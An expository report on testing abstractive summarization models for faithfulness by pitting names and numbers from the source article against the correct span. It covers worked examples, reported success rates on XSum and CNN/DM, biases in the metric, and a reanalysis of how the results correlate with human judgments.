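# Testing summarization models by attacking the names and numbers they must reproduce, and whether the results match human judgments of faithfulness

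## What is a faithful summary, and why test names and numbers?

Automatic summarization condenses a document into a shorter text that keeps its main information. Extractive systems copy whole sentences from the document, while abstractive systems write new ones. The abstractive systems discussed here are neural networks trained on large collections of articles paired with human-written summaries. Writing new sentences allows far more compression and rewording than copying, but it can also introduce statements that the article does not support. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) listed inaccurate factual details among the main defects of abstractive systems.

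These defects are easy to miss. Take an invented news item:

> A ferry ran aground outside Kelby harbour on Tuesday with 62 passengers aboard. Lifeboats took off 14 of them before the tide lifted the vessel clear. The captain, Joan Petrie, said the steering had failed. Colin Wragg, the harbour master, said the channel would stay closed until Friday.

Suppose two systems summarize an article about a ferry accident. One writes "Captain Colin Wragg has blamed a steering failure after a ferry ran aground outside Kelby harbour", and the other writes "A ferry carrying 14 passengers ran aground outside Kelby harbour on Tuesday". The first wrongly presents Wragg, who runs the harbour, as the ferry's captain, and the second gives the number of people the lifeboats took off as the number of passengers. Both sentences are fluent and on topic, and a reader without the article has no reason to doubt either.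 Real systems make the same kind of error. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) quotes an article about the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898; the machine summary said she died on that date.

In *FRSUM*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) test models for such mistakes. They stop a human-written summary just before a name or number and check whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability than the other names or numbers in the same article. They call a model's ability to pass this test "factual robustness" and report that it agrees with human judgments of faithfulness across models. If that is right, a quick computation could replace some of the slow work of checking summaries against their sources.

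### Support in the document, not truth

A summary is faithful when the source document supports everything in it, even if some of it is false. Suppose the ferry company had miscounted and 64 passengers were aboard. A summary that repeated the article's figure of 62 would still be faithful, though wrong, and correcting the figure to 64 would make it unfaithful. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, treat the article as the "world" that a summary has to match. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count paraphrases, and anything a reader can infer from the document, as supported.

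Not everyone wants to hold summarizers to this standard. Maynez and colleagues discuss an article on Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London that never mentions the year of the election, though the journalist's summary and one of the machine summaries both include "2016". They would accept this addition because it is true, and *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) calls such additions "factual hallucinations". Accepting them would have made little difference for the systems of 2020, because over 90 percent of the unsupported content from the best model that Maynez and colleagues examined was wrong.

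Whether a summary is judged faithful can depend on whether outside knowledge counts as evidence. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a dataset of popular-science articles, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted, but their scores recovered when outside knowledge counted too. Liu and colleagues explain that human writers more often add background on purpose. A test that compares names within one document has no access to outside facts, so it can assess only strict faithfulness, where the source must support every claim.

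### Kinds of error

Maynez and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse what the document contains, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add something it lacks. "Captain Colin Wragg" is intrinsic because both the title and the name come from the article. In the London example, one system produced "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", where "Nigel" is extrinsic because it does not appear in the article.

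Pagnoni and colleagues drew up a finer typology, known by the name of their dataset, FRANK. Four of its types matter most for names and numbers:

| Error type | What goes wrong | Example from the ferry item |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A main participant, or an attribute of one, is wrong | Captain Colin Wragg has blamed the steering. |
| Circumstance | The time, place or another detail around the event is wrong | The ferry ran aground on Friday. |
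| Predicate | The event or relation itself is wrong | Captain Joan Petrie has denied that the steering failed. |
| Out-of-article | The content appears nowhere in the article | The ferry had sailed from Bergen. |

The remaining types cover wrong pronouns, wrong links between statements, and sentences too ungrammatical to mean anything. Researchers still use this typology. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) planted errors of most of these types, including swapped names, in otherwise correct text to test whether language models could identify the type of error. GPT-5 correctly identified 57 percent of the entity errors.

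There is no separate error type for wrong numbers. Wu and colleagues treat circumstance errors as mainly numeric. In one of their cases, an article reported that a cat was shot twice in the shoulder and once in the leg, and the summary said it was shot twice in the leg. But a wrong weekday or town is also a circumstance error, while the ferry's 14 passengers are, under FRANK's wording, a false attribute of a main participant and so an entity error. Counts of circumstance errors are therefore only a rough guide to how often a model gets figures wrong.

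### Probabilities, one token at a time

An abstractive summarizer generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network takes in the document and the summary so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program appends a token and repeats the step. (In practice most systems of the period kept several candidate continuations in play and output the likeliest.)

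The probability of a whole name follows by multiplication. Let the ferry article be the input and "Captain" the summary so far, and suppose that the model's vocabulary splits the captain's name into "Joan", "Pet" and "rie". If the model gives "Joan" a probability of 0.5, then "Pet" 0.9 once "Joan" is in place, then "rie" 0.98, the full name has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.44. "Colin" at 0.3 followed by "Wragg" at 0.95 comes to about 0.29. In general, for a span *s* of *n* tokens,

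p(*s* | prefix, document) = p(*s*₁ | prefix, document) × p(*s*₂ | *s*₁, prefix, document) × … × p(*s*ₙ | *s*₁ … *s*ₙ₋₁, prefix, document).

Here "Joan Petrie" is the factual span, the name or number under test. "Colin Wragg" is a rival span, and the words before the factual span are the prefix. Wu and colleagues call the test an attack, a term from research on fooling neural networks with adversarial inputs. The attack succeeds when a rival span scores higher than the correct one at some step.

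The prefix comes from the reference summary, the human-written summary that the dataset pairs with the article, and the researchers feed it to the model as though the model had produced it. Training works the same way, and See and colleagues describe the network as receiving the previous word of the reference during training and the previous word of its own output in use. Feeding the model the reference text is usually called teacher forcing, which *Generalization in Generation* (2019) explains as replacing the model's predictions with the true text.

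This arrangement gives every model the same words at the same point, so the comparison does not depend on what each would have written about. But it also removes the effects of a model's earlier mistakes. Suppose the reference summary is "Captain Joan Petrie has blamed a steering failure after her ferry ran aground with 62 passengers aboard". When the test reaches 62, the prefix contains the right captain, even if the model has just ranked Wragg above her. In ordinary use the wrong captain would have stayed in the text, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) describes how one such error can cascade, because each later step builds on it. Not every model would have named the captain, either, so the test measures what a model does at a point it might never have reached by itself.

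### Two news datasets and five systems

Wu and colleagues ran the test on two collections of news. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced the first, XSum, which is built from 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's introductory sentence serves as the reference summary for the rest of the article. The articles average 431 words and the summaries 23. The summaries are heavily reworded, with about 36 percent of their words and 83 percent of their two-word sequences not occurring in the article.

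The other collection, CNN/DM, pairs articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with the bullet-point highlights that accompanied them. See and colleagues report that the average article has 781 tokens and the average summary has 56, in three or four sentences. Only about 17 percent of the words in the summaries don't appear in the article. Systems trained on these summaries stay even closer to the article's wording, often deleting words from a sentence and keeping the rest.

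The difference shows up in faithfulness. Durmus and colleagues asked people to judge sentences from the same summarizer, BERTSum, trained on either CNN/DM or XSum. They left out sentences copied from the source. On average, 95 percent of the judges called a CNN/DM sentence faithful, compared with 61 percent for an XSum sentence.

XSum uses the opening sentence of each news article as the reference summary and removes it from the article. That sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat, so the remaining text often doesn't support the summary. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9 percent of the XSum reference summaries they examined. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the article is about Olympic riding in Rio, but the reference summary is about a £240,000 bonus prize at the Badminton Horse Trials, a sum that appears nowhere in the article.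 Giving "£240,000" a low probability there is not unfaithful, even though it is the correct answer according to the reference.

The test covered five systems. One was a Transformer, the standard neural architecture for text, trained only on the summarization data. BERTSum used BERT, an existing language model, to process the article. T5, BART and PEGASUS were pre-trained on large amounts of text before they were trained to summarize. Each system received at most the first 512 tokens of an article, so the end of a CNN/DM article was often left out.

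These models were designed between 2017 and 2020, and each had to be trained on the kind of summary it was meant to produce. Current language models summarize on request, but unfaithful summaries remain a problem. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, human judges rated human-written summaries as more faithful than those of any of the five language models. Liu and colleagues also list shifted quantities among the subtle errors that automatic checkers still struggle to find.

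### Why names and numbers

Researchers test names and numbers partly because they are easy to collect. Wu and colleagues used spaCy, a software library that marks names, dates and quantities in text, to gather factual spans and alternatives to them from thousands of articles without anyone reading the articles. The claim that a steering failure caused the grounding can't be collected this way. Someone would have to write a false alternative and check that it was false.

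A program can also check a name against the reference summary. This check is less reliable for numbers. "More than 60 passengers" would be faithful to the ferry item but would not match "62". In *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, Song, Park and colleagues (2024) left numbers, dates and times out of their test because they are so easy to paraphrase, as when 15:00 becomes 3:00 PM.

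Names and numbers are also worth testing because they account for many of the errors in summaries. Wu and colleagues call them "the most common types of information errors", and their annotators' counts support this fairly well. In a sample of T5 summaries, entity and circumstance errors made up 27.5 of 30 errors on CNN/DM and 51.5 of 103.5 on XSum (the halves come from averaging two annotators).

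Their reason for taking all the rivals from the article is weaker. They cite Maynez and colleagues for the view that intrinsic errors are the most frequent kind, but that study found the reverse on XSum, where 63 to 72 percent of each system's summaries contained extrinsic errors and 17 to 20 percent contained intrinsic ones. The choice looks sound for CNN/DM, where T5's summaries had an average of 0.5 out-of-article errors across the whole sample. On XSum they had 35, more than of any other type. Rivals taken from the article can't include names that a model would bring in from elsewhere, so the test misses a large share of the errors on XSum.

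### Changing the rivals or changing the source

Wu and colleagues leave the document unchanged. The model receives the ferry item, and the test compares Petrie with Wragg. Other tests change the document, a design this report calls source substitution. Song and colleagues replace a name throughout the article and the reference summary, then compare the probability of the new name given the altered article with that of the old name given the original. They call the ability to follow such a change factual adaptiveness. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) applies the idea to recent language models. It uses two versions of a document that differ only in their central claim, one that the model agrees with and one that it disagrees with, and a judge then assesses the finished output.

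The two designs catch different failures. If Joan Petrie were a famous captain, a model might rank her name first because "Captain Joan Petrie" was common in its training text, and so pass the rival-span attack while barely using the article. Source substitution can expose this by replacing her throughout the article with an unknown Ruth Calder, so that what the model learned in training favours the wrong answer. But if the score tracks only the old and new names, the test would miss a model that raises the probability of "Ruth Calder" when that name enters the article yet still ranks the harbour master above her.

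## How does the attack on a name or number work, and how often does it succeed?

The attack takes a document, its reference summary and a trained summarizer, and produces a verdict on each name and number in the summary. It leaves the document unchanged, whereas most attacks on language systems alter the input, for example by misspelling a word or inserting a misleading sentence, and check whether the output changes.

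### The procedure

Wu and colleagues first run spaCy over the reference summary to mark its names and numbers, each of which becomes a factual span. The sentence "Captain Joan Petrie has blamed a steering failure after her ferry ran aground with 62 passengers aboard" contains two spans, so it undergoes two attacks. The prefix is the text before the span, which is "Captain" for "Joan Petrie" and everything through "with" for "62".

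They then extract names and numbers from the article and keep all those that differ from the factual span. For "Joan Petrie", the alternatives in the ferry item are Colin Wragg, Kelby, Tuesday, Friday, 62 and 14. The formula puts names and numbers in the same set, although a model would seldom choose a number after a word like "Captain". Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) used stricter matching in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. When they made false summaries from true ones, they replaced a date only with another date from the article.

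The comparison goes token by token. Let *P*ₜ(*s*) be the probability the model gives to the first *t* tokens of a span *s* after the prefix. As with a whole name, this is the product of those tokens' probabilities.

If the factual span has *n* tokens, there are *n* steps. At each one the researchers compute this value for the factual span *s* and for every rival *r*. The shortfall at step *t* is the largest lead that any rival has over the correct span, or zero if no rival leads:

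*d*ₜ = max over all *r* of max(*P*ₜ(*r*) − *P*ₜ(*s*), 0).

They then average the shortfalls:

*d* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*.

The attack succeeds if *d* is greater than zero. When a rival has more tokens than the correct span, the researchers cut it to *n* tokens. When it has fewer, they pad it with empty tokens of zero probability.

Over a whole test set, the attack success rate is the share of spans that lose:

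*E* = (number of factual spans with *d* > 0) / (number of factual spans).

Every span counts once, so a summary with six names has six times the weight of a summary with one.

The percentages in the results are the rates at which attacks succeed, although the paper's abstract describes robustness as a model's "success rate to defend against adversarial attacks". PEGASUS's rate of 20.0 percent for names on XSum therefore means that four out of five attacks failed.

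### Two worked examples

In this example, the prefix "The new mayor of Linz is" is invented, and each first name and each surname is one token. The table shows the probability of each name's first token and of the whole name.

| Example | Name | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Maria Keller (correct) | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| A | Maria Novak (rival) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | Lena Novak (correct) | 0.30 | 0.285 |
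| B | Maria Keller (rival) | 0.40 | 0.18 |

In example A, the two names begin with the same token, so they tie at step 1 and *d*₁ is 0. After "Maria", the model gives "Keller" a probability of 0.4 and "Novak" 0.5. Multiplying by 0.60, the probability of "Maria", gives 0.24 for the correct name and 0.30 for the rival, so *d*₂ is 0.06. The average of *d*₁ and *d*₂ is 0.03, and the attack succeeds. The test is meant to catch this kind of error, in which the model gives the wrong mayor a higher probability than the right one.

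Example B is less clear because the attack succeeds even though the model gives the correct full name, "Lena Novak", more than one and a half times the probability of the rival, "Maria Keller". "Maria" leads "Lena" by 0.40 to 0.30, so *d*₁ is 0.10. After "Lena", the model gives "Novak" 0.95, so the correct full name has a probability of 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. After "Maria", it gives "Keller" 0.45, so the rival has a probability of 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. The formula counts the correct name's lead as zero, so it can't make up for the earlier deficit. The average is 0.05, which is higher than the score in example A.

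"Maria" can be the most likely first token even when "Maria Keller" is less likely than another full name, because the probability of a first token includes everything that might follow it. If the article also mentions a Maria Huber, the probability of "Maria" covers both women. Even if "Maria Huber" had all of the remaining 0.22, "Lena Novak" would still be the most likely of the three full names.

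Whether example B should count as a failure depends on how the program generates text. A program that always appends the most likely token would write "Maria" and could not go back. Beam search keeps several partial summaries, so the one with "Lena" would be kept after the first step and become more probable than the one with "Maria" at the second. Wu and colleagues generate summaries with beam search, keeping six candidates on XSum and five on CNN/DM, so their test is stricter than their own generation method. It is also stricter than the general definition of factual robustness they start with, which requires only that the complete correct text be more probable than any complete alternative. Example B meets that definition.

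### Biases in the definition

The attack fails only if the model gives the correct span a probability at least as high as every rival's at every step. In an example from the paper, the correct name begins with "Alan", but the model gives "Galib" a higher probability, so the attack succeeds regardless of the surname. A deficit of 0.0001 at one step counts as much toward the success rate as a deficit of 0.5 at every step, so averaging the deficits does not affect the published percentages.

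The attack proceeds token by token, so its result can also depend on how a system's vocabulary splits a name. Suppose a model gives "Petrie" a probability of 0.40, "Peterson" 0.35 and "Peters" 0.15, and the article mentions both a Petrie and a Peterson. If each name is a single token, Petrie ranks first and the attack fails. Suppose another model gives the full names the same probabilities but splits them into "Pet" and "rie", "Peter" and "son", and "Peter" and "s". The first token "Peter" then has a probability of 0.50, the sum for Peterson and Peters, against 0.40 for "Pet", and the attack succeeds. The five systems do not all use the same vocabulary, so some of the difference between their scores may come from how they split names.

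**The number of rivals** also matters, because adding one can increase the shortfall or leave it unchanged but can never reduce it. If each rival had an independent 2 percent chance of beating the correct name, the attack would succeed 18 percent of the time with ten rivals and 45 percent of the time with thirty. Real rivals are not independent, because they share the same total probability, so these figures are only illustrative. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (Xiao and Carenini, 2022) reports an average of 27.9 named entities in an XSum article and 42.8 in a CNN/DM article. The 512-token limit on the input probably narrows this gap by cutting off the ends of longer articles. Even so, a name in a CNN/DM summary probably has more rivals, so equal success rates on the two datasets need not mean equal ability.

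A rival can be another form of the same person's name. Wu and colleagues define a rival as a span that would make the summary contradict the article, but their procedure checks only that it differs from the correct span. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* quotes an XSum article on European asylum quotas that refers to "Mr Juncker" without giving his first name. If the reference summary had "Jean-Claude Juncker", the article's "Juncker" would be a rival. A model that gave most of its probability to the surname would fail the test even though it named the right man. Such cases are likely in XSum because news stories often introduce people by their full names in the opening sentence, which XSum uses as the reference summary.

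Numbers can be written in even more ways. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, therefore treat "2,500", "2500" and "2.5K" as the same number in their measure of faithfulness, rather than relying on exact string comparison. They also accept values within 5 percent of each other as rounding, and a half-year total of $2.5 billion when the source gives $1.2 billion for one quarter and $1.3 billion for the next. In the attack, however, "2.5K" in the article would be a rival to "2,500" in the reference summary.

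When a headline rounds a number, the attack can treat the more precise figure as a wrong answer. *Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales* (2025) includes an article about a political donor's son who had to return to his former job at $64,728 a year. The headline calls it a "Puny $65K Job". If researchers attacked this figure, the model would receive only the words before it, which don't show that the number will be rounded. "$64,728" would be a faithful continuation, but it would count as a rival.

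Sometimes the prefix is too short to single out one answer. The reference summary for the article on Olympic riding in Rio begins "Germany's Michael Jung", so the prefix for "Germany" is empty. According to the article, France's Astier Nicolas took silver, so a faithful summary could also begin with "France".

The rules on length sometimes favour the model. A one-token rival such as "Keller" can beat "Maria Keller" at step 1, but its probability at step 2 is zero. A rival that begins with the whole correct span can never win. If the correct number is 62 and the article also mentions 62,000, which the vocabulary splits into "62" and ",000", the researchers would cut the rival to "62" and the two would tie. The formula doesn't check whether the number ends in the right place, so it would not detect that the model was about to write that the ferry had 62,000 passengers.

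A model can also withstand the attack when it gives the correct span a low probability. After "The new mayor of Linz is", a model might give 0.9 to "a", as the start of "a former teacher", but only 0.02 to the correct name, "Lena Novak", and 0.01 to "Maria Keller". It would withstand the attack because the correct name is still more likely than the substitute. This is reasonable when the model prefers a harmless description, but the result would be the same if the 0.9 went to a name that appears nowhere in the article.

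### Success rates for names and numbers

The table gives the success rates, in percent, that Wu and colleagues report for the five systems. Lower figures mean a more robust model.

| System | XSum, names | XSum, numbers | CNN/DM, names | CNN/DM, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 54.0 | 52.1 | 50.8 | 40.5 |
| BERTSum | 36.0 | 47.2 | 36.2 | 29.5 |
| T5 | 33.2 | 43.4 | 40.2 | 31.9 |
| BART | 25.0 | 31.6 | 32.2 | 23.8 |
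| PEGASUS | 20.0 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

Even the weakest system does much better than chance. If a program ranked 28 candidates at random, it would put the correct one first once in 28 tries on average, so about 96 percent of attacks would succeed. But the incorrect candidates are simply names and numbers from the same article, and many make no sense after the prefix. PEGASUS still ranks at least one of them above the correct candidate in at least a fifth of the attacks. Wu and colleagues expect that models would do worse if the incorrect candidates were better chosen.

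Wu and colleagues also conclude that better pre-training makes models more robust. The Transformer, which was not pre-trained, has the highest rate in every column, and PEGASUS has the lowest. But the comparison does not isolate pre-training, because they used the smaller "base" version of T5 and the "large" versions of BART and PEGASUS. T5 also did worse than BERTSum on names and numbers in CNN/DM, though only part of BERTSum was pre-trained.

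Whether names or numbers are harder depends on the dataset. On CNN/DM, names are harder for all five systems, by 7 to 10 percentage points. On XSum, numbers are harder for the four systems with pre-training, by 7 to 11 points, and the Transformer does about equally badly on both.

Wu and colleagues also report a combined rate for names and numbers, which they compare with human judgments of faithfulness. They describe it as an average over all the spans in the reference summaries, but their figures don't fit that description. All five systems were tested on the same summaries, so the proportion of spans that are numbers should be the same for each. On XSum, however, PEGASUS's combined rate of 22.4 percent matches its separate rates only if 27 percent of the spans are numbers, while the Transformer's 53.1 percent requires 47 percent. On CNN/DM, the implied proportion ranges from 18 to 42 percent.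 Rounding can't explain differences this large, so the separate rates are safer to compare.

### Why numbers are harder on XSum

Wu and colleagues argue that the rates for numbers are high on XSum because its summaries require a model to "comprehend and rewrite the numbers", whereas on CNN/DM the model can copy them from the article.

Some XSum summaries include a number that the model has to work out. Google Research's *PEGASUS* describes an article that names four frigates, which the model had to count to refer to them as a group. In such cases, the correct number may not appear in the article, which would make every number that does appear there a wrong alternative.

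*NumHG* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that reworking a number is harder than copying one. The researchers collected 27,746 news articles whose headlines contain a single number, and annotators recorded how to get that number from the article. In one article, gunmen killed 19 people in one Mexican city and 16 in another, and the headline gives the total of 35. The number could simply be copied for 65 percent of the headlines. Another 17 percent required converting a word into a figure, and the rest required rounding, arithmetic or some other change. The researchers then trained summarizers to write the headlines and checked whether the numbers matched. BART got 73.9 percent of the copied numbers right, but only 61.5 percent of those that required reasoning. The gap was also about 12 points for T5 and PEGASUS.

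The attack succeeds against numbers more often on XSum than on CNN/DM, by 11.5 percentage points for T5, 7.8 for BART and 6.8 for PEGASUS. Reworking may explain part of this difference. For it to explain all of the difference, reworked numbers would have to be at least 55 percentage points more common in XSum, assuming that reworking carries the same penalty in the attack as in the headlines. This estimate is rough because writing a number and ranking it above alternatives are different tasks, but it suggests looking for another cause.

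The most likely explanation is that many of the numbers are missing from the articles. Zhao and colleagues found that 55 percent of XSum summaries contain at least one quantity, counting dates and times as well as amounts. In the test set, however, fewer than 16 percent of the summaries have a quantity that also appears in the article. If the test set is typical, about seven in ten of the summaries that contain a quantity have none that a model could copy from the article. A careful reader could work out some of the missing numbers, but not those that appeared only in the opening sentence, which the makers of XSum removed.

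Zhao and colleagues' figures don't separate these two situations, but human judgments of whole summaries suggest that missing facts are common. In *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*, Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024) asked annotators whether they could write the reference summary using only the article sentences they had marked as important. For XSum, annotators answered "no" in 51.7 percent of cases and "partly" in another 18.1 percent. For CNN/DM, they answered "no" in only 8.2 percent.

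If missing facts make numbers harder, they should make names harder too, but T5, BART and PEGASUS all do 7 to 10 points better on XSum's names than on CNN/DM's, even though XSum's names are missing from the article more often. Xiao and Carenini found that only 40 percent of the named entities in XSum's reference summaries appear in the article, compared with 80 percent for CNN/DM. Part of the reason may be that XSum articles contain fewer competing names, but they probably contain fewer competing numbers too. Katwe and colleagues counted an average of 3.2 quantities in a sample of XSum articles, against 5.1 and 11.4 in samples of CNN/DM articles on legal and financial topics. Those topics are not typical of CNN/DM, but the counts give no reason to think that XSum articles contain more competing numbers.

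A better explanation for the difference between names and numbers is that a pre-trained model can often supply a missing name from what it learned in training. For the article that mentions only "Mr Juncker", BART produced "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The number of people injured in last night's crash is much harder to supply from training. *Hallucinated but Factual!* reports labels for 2,838 entities in BART's XSum summaries. Excluding entities that misused details from the source article, 862 had no support in it, and 441 of those were true. Maynez and colleagues had found a far smaller share of true additions in earlier systems, but they counted all unsupported content, not just entities.

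The success rates fit this account. Attacks on the Transformer, which learned only from the summarization data, succeed at least as often on XSum's names as on its numbers. PEGASUS's rate on XSum is 34 points lower than the Transformer's for names, but only 23 points lower for numbers. If knowledge from training explains this, part of PEGASUS's good score on names comes from giving a high probability to names that the article doesn't contain. This counts as robustness in the test, but a summary with such a name would be unfaithful under the strict standard.

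Some of the apparent difficulty may also come from how a rival is defined. XSum's summaries are heavily reworded, so they are more likely than CNN/DM's to give a number in a different form from the article, such as "three" for "3" or a round figure for an exact one. The article's version then counts as a rival, and a model that assigns it more probability than the reference's version fails, even though the article's version is also correct.

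Another possibility is that summarizers represent quantities poorly. *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (White, 2022) tested the encoder, which turns the input into internal vectors, by training small networks to recover numerical values from those vectors. For percentages up to 99.9, vectors from the XSum version of PEGASUS led to slightly larger errors than random vectors did. Poor representation could contribute to wrong numbers in general, but it doesn't explain why XSum is harder than CNN/DM. The XSum version of PEGASUS had smaller errors than the CNN/DM version on eight of the ten tests of numerical values, and BART's XSum version had smaller errors than its CNN/DM version on four.

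Rewriting is therefore probably part of the explanation, as Wu and colleagues say, but missing facts seem at least as important. Separate rates would show how much each contributes if they were reported for numbers in the article, numbers a reader can derive from it, and numbers it lacks.

### Attacks on the wording of the document

"Robustness" more often refers to how well a model copes with changes to its input. Chen, Long and colleagues (2023) study this in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, first by putting ordinary typing errors into documents. When "conference" became "confecence" in a sentence about a meeting of European and Mediterranean ministers, BART's summary no longer mentioned the conference and placed the ministers in Greece, although the sentence did not mention Greece.

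They also built SummAttacker, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms. It picks the word with the highest attention weight in the summarizer's network. A language model proposes ten replacements, and SummAttacker chooses the one likely to damage the summary most, using the gradient, which indicates how a small change in the input would alter the summarizer's output. It changes one word in the short documents of the Gigaword news dataset and 5 percent of the tokens in CNN/DM articles. To avoid changing facts, it leaves people's names and locations alone, although these are among the things Wu and colleagues test.

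Small changes to a document had large effects on its summary. In one document, SummAttacker replaced "government" with "party" in a sentence about Barack Obama asking voters to support his government's economic policies. BART's new summary said he had urged them to back the policies of the "gop", the opposing Republican Party. Chen and colleagues measured the overall damage with ROUGE, which scores how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. Changing a single word lowered one recent system's ROUGE score by 4 points on Gigaword, and another system lost an average of 7 points on CNN/DM.

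However, a lower ROUGE score does not necessarily mean a less faithful summary. In another example, "wildfire" is changed to "bonfire" in a report of a fire near the Sun Valley ski resort, and the summary says that winds are pushing a "bonfire" towards a ski resort. ROUGE penalizes the word because the reference uses "wildfire", but "bonfire" matches the altered document. The summary also places the resort in California, which has no basis in either version of the sentence.

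## Do the attack results track human judgments of faithfulness?

The attack does not use the summaries a model writes by itself, so it can test faithfulness only if the models that do badly on it also write more unfaithful summaries. To check this, Wu and colleagues compared each system's attack success rate with its human error rate, the share of its summaries that annotators judged unfaithful. They took most of these judgments from two earlier annotation studies.

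The table gives both rates in percent, and the attack rate combines names and numbers. It also gives ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest series of words that a summary shares with the reference in the same order. Lower rates and higher ROUGE-L scores are better.

| System | XSum, attack | XSum, human error | XSum, ROUGE-L | CNN/DM, attack | CNN/DM, human error | CNN/DM, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
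| Transformer | 53.1 | 96.9 | 24.0 | 48.0 | 74.8 | 35.9 |
| BERTSum | 40.1 | 83.7 | 31.2 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 38.8 |
| T5 | 37.3 | 82.0 | 33.1 | 37.5 | 26.7 | 40.2 |
| BART | 26.7 | 66.7 | 36.9 | 29.0 | 24.7 | 40.5 |
| PEGASUS | 22.4 | 60.7 | 39.1 | 28.3 | 13.3 | 40.5 |

Wu and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.57 and a Spearman correlation of 0.60 between the attack rate and the human error rate. They call this "good consistency" and see great potential for using the attack to assess faithfulness.

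Pearson's coefficient measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line. For attack rates *x* and error rates *y* with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*, it is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²].

Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on how closely the two measures agree on the order of the systems. If the attack tracks unfaithfulness, its correlation with human-judged error should be positive, while ROUGE-L's should be negative.

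### One correlation from two datasets

The modest correlation of 0.57 understates how well the two measures agree, because it pools all ten combinations of system and dataset. It therefore compares PEGASUS on XSum with BERTSum on CNN/DM, although the articles, summary style and task all differ. Calculating the correlation this way reproduces both published coefficients exactly.

The result is much stronger when the datasets are analyzed separately. The correlations in the next table were calculated for this report from Wu and colleagues' published figures, except for the 0.57, which they reported.

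| Pearson correlation with human error | XSum | CNN/DM | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rate, combined | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Attack rate, names only | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Attack rate, numbers only | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.98 | −0.95 | −0.85 |

On XSum, the combined attack rate ranks the five systems in the same order as the annotators, giving a Spearman's coefficient of 1.0. On CNN/DM, the coefficient is 0.9 because the ranking reverses one pair, BERTSum and T5, whose human-annotated error rates differ by only half a point.

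Pooling the two datasets weakens the correlation because their average attack rates are almost the same, 35.9 percent on XSum and 35.2 on CNN/DM, but their average human error rates are very different, 78.0 and 33.3 percent. The gap between the human error averages accounts for 62 percent of the variation in human error across the ten points, and the attack rate barely reflects that gap. A measure with the same average on both datasets could reach a pooled correlation of at most 0.62, even if it followed human error perfectly within each dataset. The published correlation of 0.57 is close to that maximum.

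Comparing systems in pairs gives the same result. When both systems come from the same dataset, the one with the higher attack rate also has the higher error rate in human judgments in 19 of 20 pairs. When they come from different datasets, this holds in only 14 of 25 pairs, little better than chance.

The separate results for names and numbers are a useful check, given the inconsistencies in the combined rates. Within each dataset, both agree closely with human-judged error. When the datasets are pooled, however, the correlation is 0.36 for names and 0.90 for numbers. Attacks on numbers succeed more often on XSum, where human-judged error is also higher, but attacks on names succeed slightly less often there for most systems. The pooled correlation therefore depends heavily on how hard each kind of span is in each dataset, which has little to do with whether the attack can distinguish more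 faithful systems from less faithful ones.

Pooling can also make a measure look better than it is. Pagnoni and colleagues plotted human judgments against scores from FEQA, an automatic metric that generates questions from a summary and answers them from the article. The two rose together across all the data, but the trend was almost flat within the summaries of any one system on one dataset. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore recommend partial correlation, which removes the part of each measure that the system and dataset predict and correlates the rest. A simple version for the attack subtracts each dataset's average attack rate from its five attack rates, and its average error rate from its five error rates. The correlation across all ten points then rises from 0.57 to 0.87.

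### Errors that the rivals cannot reveal

The kinds of error that systems make partly explain the gap between the datasets. The table gives the full counts from Wu and colleagues' annotation of 100 T5 summaries from each dataset.

| Error type | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 24.5 | 13.0 |
| Circumstance | 27.0 | 14.5 |
| Out-of-article | 35.0 | 0.5 |
| Predicate | 16.0 | 1.5 |
| Other | 1.0 | 0.5 |
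| Total | 103.5 | 30.0 |

T5's attack rates on the two datasets are nearly identical, at 37.3 and 37.5 percent, but its XSum summaries contain more than three times as many errors. Of the 73.5 additional errors, 34.5 are out-of-article errors, which the attack can't reveal, and 14.5 are predicate errors, which it doesn't test for.

That leaves 24 additional entity and circumstance errors, the types the attack is meant to catch. XSum has nearly twice as many of these as CNN/DM, even though its summaries are much shorter, so the absence of outside rivals is not the whole explanation. CNN/DM articles contain more rival names, which probably raises the attack rate there without making the summaries worse. Systems trained on CNN/DM may also usually have a sentence to copy when they must choose between names.

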